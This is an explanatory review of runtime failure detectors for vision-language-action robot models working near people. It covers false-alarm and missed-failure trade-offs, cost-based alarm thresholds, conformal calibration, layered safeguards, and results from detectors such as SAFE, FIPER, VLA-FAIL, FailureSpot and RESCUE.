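# False alarms and missed failures in AI failure detectors for robots near people: weighing the costs and layering the safeguards

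## The two errors, their costs and the idea of protective layers

A failure detector, also called a monitor, is software that scores a running robot for signs of failure and raises an alarm when the score passes a set value, the threshold. The alarm triggers an intervention, in which the robot stops, retreats, restarts the job or calls a person. Many recent detectors are meant for robots that run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. A VLA will attempt almost any job a person can describe, including jobs it does badly. *SAFE* (2025), a paper that introduced a detector for these models, put their success rates at up to 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones.

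Detectors make two kinds of mistake. A missed failure is a failure that triggers no alarm, or triggers one too late to help. A false alarm is an alarm during a run that would have gone well. With a given detector, a designer can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other, so someone has to decide how serious each is. When the robot works near people, that decision also depends on what other safeguards could keep a fault from injuring someone.

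### One robot and four outcomes

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, has a running example of a household robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. Suppose someone is cooking at the same counter. A failure detector could check whether the latest camera image is still fresh, whether successive planned movements agree, whether the cup is getting nearer to the sink, or what a predictive model expects to happen next. The detector in *SAFE* instead condenses the VLA's internal activity into one number at each step. When that number exceeds the threshold, the robot abandons the task or a person takes over.

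Whatever the evidence, each run ends in one of four ways.

| | The run would have failed | The run would have gone well |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm: the robot stops before the cup slips | False alarm: the robot stops with a firm grip, and someone has to restart it |
| **No alarm** | Missed failure: the cup falls | Correct silence: the cup reaches the shelf |

The "would have" in the column headings is hard to establish in practice, because an alarm changes the run it interrupts. If the robot stops and the cup stays whole, an onlooker cannot tell whether the stop saved the cup or was unnecessary. Gao and colleagues warn against counting such an alarm as false just because no failure followed, and ask for independent evidence of what was about to happen. They also stress lead time, the interval between the alarm and the failure. An alarm half a second before the cup slips comes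 too late if the arm needs a full second to lower it to the counter, so for practical purposes the run is a missed failure.

### The threshold and the trade-off curve

Both errors exist because the evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with an eye test. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and eyes with glaucoma between 10 and 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and wrongly diagnose some healthy ones. Lowering the cut-off to 20 catches more glaucoma but also produces more wrong diagnoses. The failure scores of a robot's successful and failed runs overlap in the same way, because a successful run may include a hesitation that looks like a failure, and a failed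 run may look smooth until the last moment.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real failures that a detector catches against the share of good runs that it interrupts, for every possible threshold. The name comes from electronic signal detection. The curve starts at the lower left, where the detector never raises an alarm, and bends up to the upper right, where it always does. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast screening. If radiologists follow up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly recall 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95% and 50%, so finding 15 more of every 100 cancers would mean wrongly recalling 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

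Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, such as data from a touch sensor in the gripper, which raises the whole curve. The usual measure of a detector's quality is therefore the area under the curve, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. This area equals the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failing run than to a randomly chosen good one. It does not determine where on the curve a particular robot should operate.

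Unlike the score in the eye test, a robot failure detector's score develops during the run, so the threshold also affects when the warning comes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compared several ways of setting the threshold. Methods that capped the false-alarm rate produced higher thresholds and interrupted fewer good runs, but their warnings came much later. A detector with a high threshold can therefore catch a failure too late for anyone to prevent it.

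The far end of the curve is easy to reach but useless. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a software layer that screened every action a robot proposed. The layer scored perfectly on safety violations, so it would have passed an acceptance test that counted only those, but it kept the robot's task success at zero.

### A failed task and a harmed person

So far "failure" has meant a cup that does not arrive, and most learned detectors use the word in the same sense. Readers can easily infer more from these detectors' results than the training data supports. *SAFE* labelled each recorded run 1 if the robot failed to accomplish the task and 0 if it succeeded. Under such labels, a run counts as a failure if the robot drops a cup on an empty floor, but as a success if its elbow strikes the cook before it places the cup on the shelf.

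Researchers who test robots for safety have begun to score task success and safety separately. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a set of simulated tests, sorts every run into one of four classes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of unsafe success. A robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is leaning on the can. When the robot moves the can, the bottle falls, but the standard checker records a success because the can is on the plate.

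In simulation, robots often complete their tasks unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 VLAs on existing household and tabletop tasks and checked each run against limits on, for example, contact force, the tilt of a carried object and the movement of objects that the robot should have left alone. In the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each model's successful runs broke at least one limit. Some of these limits are strict, and breaking them would not necessarily hurt anyone. For example, pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation. The results show that task success is a poor measure of careful movement, but they don't measure the danger to bystanders, because the simulated kitchens contain no people.

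Task failure and danger do go together to some extent. In *SafeManip* (2026), another set of simulated tests, failed runs had roughly 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per safety-relevant situation as successful ones. A detector that stops failing runs will therefore prevent some unsafe behaviour, but it won't prevent the violations in successful runs, which still broke a safety rule in 0.7% to 4.1% of safety-relevant situations.

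A monitor designed specifically for safety can also perform poorly. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports on a monitor built to catch rule violations by a robot. At the sensitivity its developers chose, it missed 38.7% of all violations and 75.2% of those that involved coming too close to a person. An average over all kinds of failure can hide a much worse rate for the kind that matters most, so anyone weighing the two errors needs to specify which failures they are counting.

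### When to act on an alarm

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) treat predicting a failure and deciding to intervene as different problems, because an alarm's value also depends on how common failures are, when the alarm comes and what the intervention can achieve. The decision follows an old rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001) states this rule in general form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

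Let p be the probability that the present run will end in the failure in question. Let C_false be the cost of stopping a run that would have gone well, and C_miss the cost of letting a failing run continue. For now, assume that a stop prevents all of the harm. If the robot stops, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false, because the stop is a waste only when the run was fine. If it carries on, the expected loss is p × C_miss. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

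p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If both errors are equally bad, the robot should stop when failure is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop when the probability of failure exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At a failure probability of 0.5%, it should therefore stop even though the run will almost certainly go well. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 unit, carrying on has an expected loss of 5 units, and stopping has an expected loss of just under 1. Elkan makes the same point with a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

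The costs can include lost time, pain or a damaged reputation as well as money, provided that they are all measured on one scale and from one baseline. Elkan shows how easily people get the baseline wrong, citing a widely used data set on bank loans whose published costs contradict each other. The equivalent mistake with a robot is to treat a justified stop as having no cost, when it takes as much time as a needless one. C_miss should therefore be the *extra* loss from missing a failure, compared with having stopped for it in time.

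Medicine has used the rule for decades. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) write the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is the good treatment does a sick patient and harm is the damage it does a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. They surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, and found that fewer chose to treat when the ratio of benefit to harm was lower, as the rule predicts. But a model that also allowed for intuition and anticipated regret matched the participants' choices better than the formula alone, even though the researchers had given them the calculated threshold. People who set thresholds for robots may well depart from the formula in similar ways.

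The medical version also makes plain what happens when the remedy is weak. Suppose that stopping averts only a fraction e of the harm, perhaps because the arm is already moving fast or the hot water is already falling. The expected saving from a stop shrinks to p × e × C_miss, and the threshold becomes

C_false / (C_false + e × C_miss).

With the same 1,000-to-1 costs, a stop that averts half the harm is worth making when the probability of failure is above about 0.2%. The threshold rises to about 1% if the stop averts a tenth of the harm, and to about 9% if it averts a hundredth. An intervention that comes too late to help has e = 0 and is never worth making, however accurate the alarm. C_false is also higher if the stop itself can hurt someone.

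*Removable Defects* (2026) therefore treats the threshold as an economic quantity that engineers should be able to change when the stakes change. A robot that moves from washing plastic cups to carrying boiling water needs a more sensitive setting even if its software stays the same.

A 0.1% threshold is harder to apply than to derive, because a detector's score is seldom a probability. One version of the *SAFE* detector adds a number between 0 and 1 to its score at every step, so the score rises throughout the run and can go well above 1. Developers have to work out what a given score means from recorded runs, and for rare failures they need a great many. According to Gao and colleagues, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 50 such trials, the rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Developers would need about 3,000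 failure-free runs below the alarm threshold to show that such runs fail less than once in a thousand times. Examples of failures are even scarcer, since a well-run system prevents them, and *Removable Defects* suggests looking for them in historical records, simulation and other systems' accidents.

### Rare hazards and empty alarms

Failure prevalence, the share of runs that would fail if nobody intervened, strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose a fleet of kitchen robots performs one million operations, 100 of which would end in a failure that could injure someone. The detector catches 95% of these failures and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

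| | Hazardous failure ahead | No hazardous failure ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| **No alarm** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94%) are real, so a person who answers them will find nothing wrong about 105 times for each real hazard. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) described the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false warnings.

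Even though more than 99% of these alarms are false, the robot should still act on them if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The 0.94% probability of a real failure is more than nine times the 0.1% threshold. If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 1,000, the total loss is 100,000 units without the detector and 14,999 with it, of which 5,000 come from the five misses and 9,999 from the false alarms. The detector therefore removes about 85% of the loss. If a miss were only 50 times as bad as a needless stop, using the detector would raise the loss from 5,000 units to 10,249. The two options break even at a ratio of about 105.

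Rarity also affects where on the ROC curve the detector should operate. According to Swets and colleagues, the slope of the curve at the best threshold equals the odds against the condition multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. For the kitchen robots this is 9,999 × 1/1,000, or about 10. Each extra percentage point of false alarms, about 10,000 stops, therefore has to add ten percentage points of detection, or ten hazards at 1,000 units each. The looser setting in the breast-screening example adds only half a point of detection for each point of false alarms, which would be far too little here. When hazards are rare enough, the best setting can be a strict one even if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

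This arithmetic treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but people's reactions make that doubtful. Drivers dislike false warnings, as Parasuraman and colleagues noted, and people who hear too many stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Sorkin and Woods from 1985 showing that a person with an automatic alarm may do better than a person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. If staff come to ignore half of the kitchen robots' alarms, they will respond to only 47 or 48 of every 95 hazards the detector catches.

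Automatic stops have the same problem. Brandt (2023), in *The dual aspects of robot safety*, an article syndicated from the robot maker Universal Robots, compares two otherwise identical factory robots, one that stops at a contact force of 1 newton and one that stops at 50. Both are gentle enough in his simplified example, but the more sensitive robot may halt for a loose cable or an accidental touch. These "nuisance stops" give workers a reason to bypass the protection, so a false alarm both wastes time and makes later misses more likely. As a robot maker, Universal Robots has an interest in defending less sensitive machines, though the mechanism Brandt describes does not depend on that interest.

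One remedy is to run the detector only when the hazard can occur. If a person is within the robot's reach in just 10,000 of the million operations, and all 100 hazardous failures fall among these, a detector limited to those operations, with the same error rates, would produce 95 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be real. To achieve this gain, another safeguard must detect when a person is within reach.

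### Protective layers

A protective layer is a safeguard meant to prevent or limit harm when the others fail. Engineers normally use several, in a rough order of preference: remove the hazard, limit it physically, detect trouble and stop the robot, and supervise and instruct people.

In the kitchen, removing the hazard could mean giving the robot plastic cups instead of glass ones, keeping knives out of its sink, or having it wash up when nobody is there. Physical limits include a weak motor, soft padding and a short arm. The next group includes the failure detector and sensors that stop the arm when a person comes near. The last group includes the cook who watches the robot and the label telling people to keep their hands away. The groups are ordered by how much has to go right at the moment of danger. A plastic cup cannot shatter into sharp pieces, whatever the software does. A detector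 has to sense the problem, raise the alarm in time and trigger a response that works. A supervisor has to do all of that while staying alert and close enough to act.

Limiting and detecting overlap more than the list suggests. Gao and colleagues note that designers can limit contact force through the mechanics or through active control, which depends on reliably detecting the contact. They also describe the safety filter, a program that checks each command against set limits and replaces unsafe ones even when no alarm has sounded. The filter needs fresh sensor data and an available safe alternative, while a hardware limit, such as a motor that cannot push harder than a certain force, needs neither. Brandt adds that protective functions on industrial robots are usually required to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

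Physical limits and detectors also disrupt a robot's work in different ways. Limiting an arm's speed never causes a false alarm, but it slows every run, including the 999,900 in which nothing dangerous would have happened. A detector has little effect until it interrupts a run, but adding more detectors causes more interruptions. If either of two independent detectors can stop the robot, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, together they interrupt almost 2% of good runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges this risk for Sentinel, a monitor that pairs a check for erratic movement with a check for lack of progress. According to Gao and colleagues, the pairing also identified 18% more failures than either check alone.

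Outer layers can raise the detector's stopping threshold by making misses less harmful. If limits on speed and force reduce the cost of a miss from 1,000 units to 50, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 2%. The alarms in the kitchen example, of which 0.94% were real, would no longer be worth acting on, and the designer could choose a stricter threshold that interrupts less work. This holds only for the harm that the limits reduce, since a slow, gentle arm can still scald someone if it is holding a pan of boiling water.

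The appeal of layers is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose that, when a hazardous failure begins, the safeguard that keeps people at a distance fails one time in ten, the detector misses one time in twenty, and the force limit fails to prevent injury one time in ten. The chance that all three fail is

1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/2,000.

Three mediocre safeguards together would let through one hazardous failure in 2,000. In the fleet with 100 such failures per million operations, the expected injury rate would be about one in 20 million operations. The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. If the distance safeguard fails because steam from the sink clouds a camera that the detector also relies on, the detector will miss the same failures. The fraction it misses then rises from 1/20 to 1, and the combined figure rises to 1/100, twenty times as high.

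## Learned failure detectors on manipulation robots

Robot arms that pick up, place, push and fold objects can fail in more ways than a developer could write rules for, so researchers build failure detectors that learn from recorded runs. Most earlier detectors learned a single task, which is enough for a robot with one job but not for a VLA, whose users can give it a new instruction at any time. The detector in *SAFE* covers many tasks, including some absent from its training data. Researchers have built several later detectors on it or compared them with it.

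### From internal activity to an alarm

A VLA plans a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the VLA plans again. In each cycle, every layer of the network turns its input into a long list of numbers. SAFE copies the list from the last layer, just before the VLA converts it into movements.

The developers checked whether these lists contain any sign of failure by plotting each list from π0-FAST, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, as a point on a plane. In simulated household tasks, the points from failed runs clustered in the same region, whatever the task. In one run, the points stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it. On a real arm, the points from successful and failed runs overlapped. The developers suspect this is because the real tasks were more varied, so the robot failed in more varied ways.

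A small neural network, which comes in two versions, then converts each list into a failure score. SAFE-MLP processes each cycle separately, and its score rises throughout the run. SAFE-LSTM carries information from one cycle to the next, and its score stays between 0 and 1. Both learn from successful and failed runs. Training takes less than a minute, and scoring adds less than a millisecond to each cycle.

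The last step is to set the threshold. The developers record how the score develops in successful runs that the network did not train on. For each moment of a run, they set the threshold to the average score plus a margin, wide enough that a chosen share of these runs stays below the threshold from start to finish. The threshold changes during the run because a score that is normal near the end could be a bad sign at the beginning. This is a form of conformal calibration, which means setting a threshold from recorded runs so that one kind of error stays below a chosen rate on similar future runs.

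### Tests on simulated and real arms

The developers tested SAFE on two sets of simulated tasks. LIBERO-10 has ten long household tasks. Three VLAs attempted each task 50 times, with success rates between 53.7% and 85.2%. From SimplerEnv, the developers used eight shorter tasks, with 100 runs of each. They also tested SAFE on a real Franka Emika Panda arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a knife on a plate. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task, 780 in all. In every test they kept some tasks out of training (three of the 13 on the real arm) to see how well the detector worked on tasks it had not seen.

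In the LIBERO tests, differences in run length could have made a failure detector look better than it was. The simulator ends a successful run as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues until time runs out, so a detector that only counted seconds would separate the two perfectly. To prevent this, the developers compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

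On unseen simulated tasks, SAFE-MLP had an average area under the ROC curve of 78 out of 100, compared with 74 for the best of the other methods. A value of 78 means that if we pick one failed and one successful run at random, the detector gives the failed run the higher score about 78% of the time, not that it catches 78% of failures.

On the real arm, SAFE-MLP's ROC figure was 87 on familiar tasks but only 64 on unseen ones, which was still the best result of any method tested. A detector that misranks 36 of every 100 pairs of failed and successful runs gives weak evidence for stopping a robot, and the developers designed this one for real robots doing unfamiliar jobs. They also collected the real runs so that half were failures. This does not affect the ROC figure, but it would make alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be in a kitchen where failures are rare.

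The timing was more encouraging. SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before the point at which people watching recordings of the failed runs said they would have taken over. For π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The arm has hardly moved by then, so the detector is presumably picking up a difficult starting scene rather than a mistake. Other failures came with little warning, and the human observers saw nothing wrong until the robot ran out of time.

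### What the calibration guarantees

The designer of a SAFE-style detector chooses a level, α. The chance that a future successful run triggers an alarm at any point is at most α, provided that the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, as if someone had drawn them all from the same pool and shuffled them.

With α = 5%, the expected number of needless stops in 200 successful runs is up to

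200 × 0.05 = 10.

With a false alarm rate of about 5% per run, a robot that successfully completed 200 jobs a day would interrupt about ten of them for no reason, though the actual count would usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance. The rate applies to whole runs, so a robot that does many short jobs will stop more often per hour than one that does a few long ones.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration uses only successful runs. If the failure score were a random number unrelated to what the robot was doing, calibration would still limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs. But the alarm would also go off in only 5% of failing runs, so the detector would miss the other 95%.

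The guarantee can also fail when the robot is given new tasks. SAFE calibrated its detector on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, where false alarms exceeded the chosen level in three of the five benchmarks. Successful runs on a new task may score higher than successful runs on the familiar ones, and the calibration data would not show this.

### Bounding missed failures

To limit misses in the same way, a developer has to calibrate on recorded failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, by Rachel Luo and colleagues, takes this approach, which relies only on how the detector's scores rank.

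Suppose developers have recorded n failed runs and noted the highest score that each one reached. They set the threshold at the lowest of these n values, so that the detector would have caught every recorded failure. Now a new failure occurs. If it comes from the same pool as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it comes last, and the chance of that is

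1 / (n + 1).

For 1/(n + 1) to be no more than 1%, the number of recorded failures, n, must be at least 99. With fewer, the developers can guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% only by raising an alarm on every run. A 0.1% bound requires at least 999 recorded failures.

Even with 99 failures, the 1% miss rate is an average over all the sets of failures the developers might have recorded. For any particular set, there is about a 5% chance that the true miss rate is above 3%. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, they would need 299 failures, all scoring above the threshold. The threshold also depends entirely on the lowest-scoring failure. If that run looked almost normal, the threshold has to be so low that many good runs will cross it. With 999 failures, the developers could instead use the tenth-lowest score, which gives the same 1% bound (10/1,000) without relying on a single odd run.

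With 30 failed runs per task, SAFE's real-robot experiment could support a miss-rate bound no lower than 1/31, or about 3%, for any one task. Pooling all 390 failed runs would be enough for a 1% bound, but that bound would apply only to failures drawn from the same mix of 13 tasks. Developers also have to decide what counts as catching a failure. If they use the highest score of the whole run, an alarm that comes after the cup has broken counts as a success. To bound the rate of failures that aren't caught in time, they would have to use the highest score reached while there was still time to act, which requires knowing when that time ended.

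Failures that could injure someone are much harder to collect than dropped cups. In the kitchen fleet from the earlier example, with 100 hazardous failures per million operations, recording 99 of them would take about 990,000 operations. Nobody could intervene during those operations, because an intervention would hide how the run would have ended. Each recorded example would be an injury or a near miss. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* cites the danger to the robot and its surroundings as a reason to use no failure data, and acknowledges that its method therefore cannot bound misses. Developers can stage failures with dummies or in simulation, but the bound then holds for staged failures, and someone has to show that real ones resemble them.

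### Requiring two warning signs

Later detectors change the evidence they use, the rule for raising an alarm or the labels used in training. Their results cannot be ranked against each other because each team used its own tasks, robot models and measures of success.

FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, learns only from successful runs. One of its two scores measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small network is trained on images from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, random network, and it does this badly on unfamiliar images. The other score measures how uncertain the robot's control model is. FIPER samples many alternative plans from the model at each step and checks how scattered they are. A few tight clusters are acceptable, because there may be several good ways to grasp a cup, but a spread with no clusters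 suggests that the model has no clear plan.

Neither sign alone reliably predicts failure, because a robot can often handle an unfamiliar scene and a moment's indecision may pass. FIPER therefore adds up each score over a short period and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. The developers tested it on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, and changed the objects or starting positions in some runs. They also tried three kinds of threshold and a rule that lets either score trigger the alarm.

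| Alarm when | Threshold | Missed failures | False alarms | Average alarm time (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal, changes over time | 28% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, constant | 41% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores are high | Simple percentile at each moment | 9% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, changes over time | 2% | 82% | 8% |
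| Either score is high | Conformal, constant | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Simple percentile at each moment | 0% | 95% | 2% |

The developers' headline results use the threshold in the third row, which the guarantee on false alarms does not cover. A simple percentile threshold might be the value that 95% of the calibration runs stay below at a given moment. Different good runs exceed it at different moments, so many more than 5% will exceed it at least once during a run. The two conformal thresholds avoid this because they are set using each run as a whole. Even so, their false-alarm rates of 13% and 16% are higher than the 1% to 10% the developers calibrated them for. The altered objects and positions probably explain the excess, since the guarantee applies only to runs like those in the calibration set.

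The kitchen detector in the earlier example, which missed 5% of failures and interrupted 1% of good runs, was far better than any result in this table. The developers suggest the either-score rule where a failure could endanger people. It warns very early and misses few failures, but it interrupts more than half of all good runs.

Comparing the movements planned by two copies of a robot model can reduce false alarms, though in one test this method missed somewhat more failures than an image-based detector. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both copies on the same data in a different order and used the disagreement between their planned movements as the failure score. The copies should agree in situations that the data covers well. This detector raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with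 58% and 54% for two detectors that look for unfamiliar images, one of which is the image half of FIPER. Its average accuracy, weighting failed and successful runs equally, was 72%, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. By the same calculation, the better of the two image-based detectors caught about 70%.

Comparing copies of the model also takes time. On the real robot, comparing two copies was 73% accurate and added 89 milliseconds to each planning cycle. Comparing four was 78% accurate but added 251 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at half a metre per second travels more than 12 centimetres. A faster version, which slightly perturbs one model instead of training a second, was 68% accurate and added 29 milliseconds.

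### Accepting either warning sign

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies the either-score rule to a different pair of scores. The first measures how far the VLA's internal activity is from its activity on the data used to fine-tune it. The second compares each new plan with the unused part of the previous one, where the two overlap. In a healthy run they roughly agree, but if the planned hand position keeps changing from one plan to the next, the robot is likely to be failing. Both scores use numbers that the VLA already produces or can compute in parallel, so the detector slows each cycle by only 1% to 2%.

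The two scores catch different failures. The plan-comparison score detects jerky, erratic movement, but only after it has persisted for a while. The internal-activity score tends to respond sooner and does better when the robot keeps repeating a failed action. On a task with blocks, the internal-activity score caught 7% of one VLA's failures, the plan-comparison score caught 47%, and the two combined caught 52%.

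Performance varied widely across the six real tasks, even though the researchers calibrated every threshold at the same 5% level.

| Task and VLA | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 100% | 14% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% | 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 69% | 33% |
| Blocks, X-VLA | 52% | 0% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 33% | 0% |

Part of the variation comes from the small calibration sets, since Seligmann and colleagues used only 20 successful runs for each. By the same ranking argument as before, a 5% limit on false alarms puts the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusual success can raise it enough that the detector misses many failures. Either score can trigger an alarm, so the two 5% limits together allow a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. The drawer task's rate of 33% is well above that, but the percentages are rough because each test had only about 60 runs left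 after calibration.

The researchers measured delay and precision, the share of alarms that are real, in a single score. They averaged the alarm time over many thresholds and counted a missed failure as an alarm at the very end. The combined detector scored between 0.08 and 0.49, where 0 is ideal, depending on the task and VLA. It was quickest on a stacking task and slowest on one involving cups.

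Some failures affect neither score. A VLA may skip part of its instruction and do the wrong thing while its internal activity stays familiar and its plans stay consistent, or it may stop halfway as if it had finished. Seligmann and colleagues state that their detector offers no formal safety guarantee and that a robot working around people cannot rely on it alone.

### Marking when a failure begins

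SAFE learns from labels that apply to whole runs. If a robot works normally for 20 seconds and then drops the cup, the training data treats all 20 seconds as failure. The detector therefore learns to associate some normal behaviour with failure, which could make its alarms come too early or too late. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) had people mark when each run went off course. They also marked when a robot recovered, since a successful run can include a mistake. With a label for the whole run, an alarm during such a mistake would count as false.

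Marking every run frame by frame is slow, so the researchers first trained the detector on automatic hints, such as plans that contradict each other, movements close to zero and unusually large movements. They then used the detector to find the runs it was least sure about, and had people mark only those, up to 15% of the runs.

The benefit depended on the VLA. The table shows each detector's area under the ROC curve on unseen LIBERO tasks, using the detector's better version in each column.

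| Detector | π0, whole runs | π0, single moments | π0-FAST, whole runs | π0-FAST, single moments | OpenVLA, whole runs | OpenVLA, single moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot | 82 | 91 | 83 | 86 | 56 | 67 |
| SAFE | 68 | 77 | 73 | 82 | 57 | 68 |

The improvement is large with π0, but there is none with OpenVLA, where both detectors do only slightly better than guessing when scored on whole runs. Ma and colleagues point out that OpenVLA plans one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. SAFE's results here are mostly lower than those its developers reported, because this experiment trained it on only three tasks instead of seven.

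At its most accurate setting, FailureSpot raised its alarms slightly before the average moment at which people marked the start of failure. This result appears only in a plot, with no table of false alarms and misses at a fixed threshold, so it is better evidence of how well the detector ranks moments than of how often it would interrupt a working robot.

Ma and colleagues also found that the three VLAs tend to fail in different ways. π0 often repeats the same failed grasp, OpenVLA tends to freeze, and π0-FAST more often swings its arm about. All of these count equally as task failures, but a swinging arm is much more dangerous to a person nearby than a frozen one.

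### Tracking objects and their positions

A robot can also move smoothly and confidently while handling the wrong object. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) addresses this by tracking the robot's hand and the objects on the table in camera images, and recording their positions, speeds and distances from each other. The simpler of its two scores compares each object's path with the nearest path in successful demonstrations, and checks whether the objects move in relation to each other as they should. The other uses a neural network to predict where the objects will go next and treats a large prediction error as a warning. In one table-setting run, the simpler score flagged a misplaced cup even though the movement looked normal.

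The researchers tested both scores on four existing tasks and two new ones, setting a table and sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt. After calibration, the simpler score's correlation with the true labels averaged 0.68 on the existing tasks and 0.64 on the new ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best earlier detector scored 0.22 and 0.33. The neural network was less accurate overall. On the new tasks, it detected 82% to 84% of failing moments and wrongly flagged 20% of normal moments in waste sorting and 8% in table setting.

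These rates are measured per moment, so they are not comparable with false-alarm rates for whole runs. If a detector flags 8% of normal moments and the robot stops at the first flag, it may interrupt most of its good runs. The averages after calibration also come from α values between 0.80 and 0.95, which would allow at least one alarm in 80% to 95% of successful runs if applied to whole runs. The simpler score performed best at much stricter values, between 0.05 and 0.15, so it is the more promising of the two for a robot that has to complete its tasks. Rolland and colleagues call their calibrated level approximate because they left out a correction that the strict guarantee requires.

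Object tracking also has limits. The software records only the centre of each object, so it cannot detect that a cup is upside down. It does not suit liquids or cloth, and it needs the camera to keep every object in view. It tracks only the robot's hand and the objects used in the task, so another safeguard has to detect a cook's hand reaching across the counter.

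## When acting on an alarm costs more than it saves: the RESCUE experiment

The detectors described so far are scored on how well they tell failed runs from successful ones, but those scores do not measure what acting on an alarm achieves. Ordinary recordings cannot show this either, but in a simulator researchers can return to the same moment and try both stopping and carrying on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did so in October 2026 with RESCUE, a method for testing a detector together with the intervention it triggers. On their two main sets of tasks, they found no detector whose alarms were clearly worth acting on.

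### Replaying the same moment

Two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, attempted simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO family, mostly in versions altered by changes such as noisier camera images. They made 1,562 attempts and failed 262 times. Every eight or ten steps, the software saved the complete state of the simulator and the VLA. The researchers then restarted the task several times from each of 10,083 saved points, producing 128,340 alternative endings, or branches.

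In some branches the VLA continued, while in others the arm first ran a fixed recovery routine. It froze, lowered and opened its gripper if the gripper was closed, and backed away, and then the VLA resumed control. Small random disturbances to the movements let branches from the same point end differently. To check the method, the researchers replayed 3,000 saved points under the original conditions, and every replay reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly.

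The RESCUE experiment defines a moment in a run as recoverable if at least one available action gives the robot at least a 50% chance of finishing the task in the time left. The researchers estimated this chance cautiously. Two successes in four branches were not enough to count a moment as recoverable, and they ran up to 16 branches when the answer was in doubt. The last recoverable moment in a run is its recoverability horizon.

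| VLA and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable at some point by continuing | Recoverable at some point by the recovery routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, movements disturbed | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, movements disturbed more | 87 | 51 | 41 |

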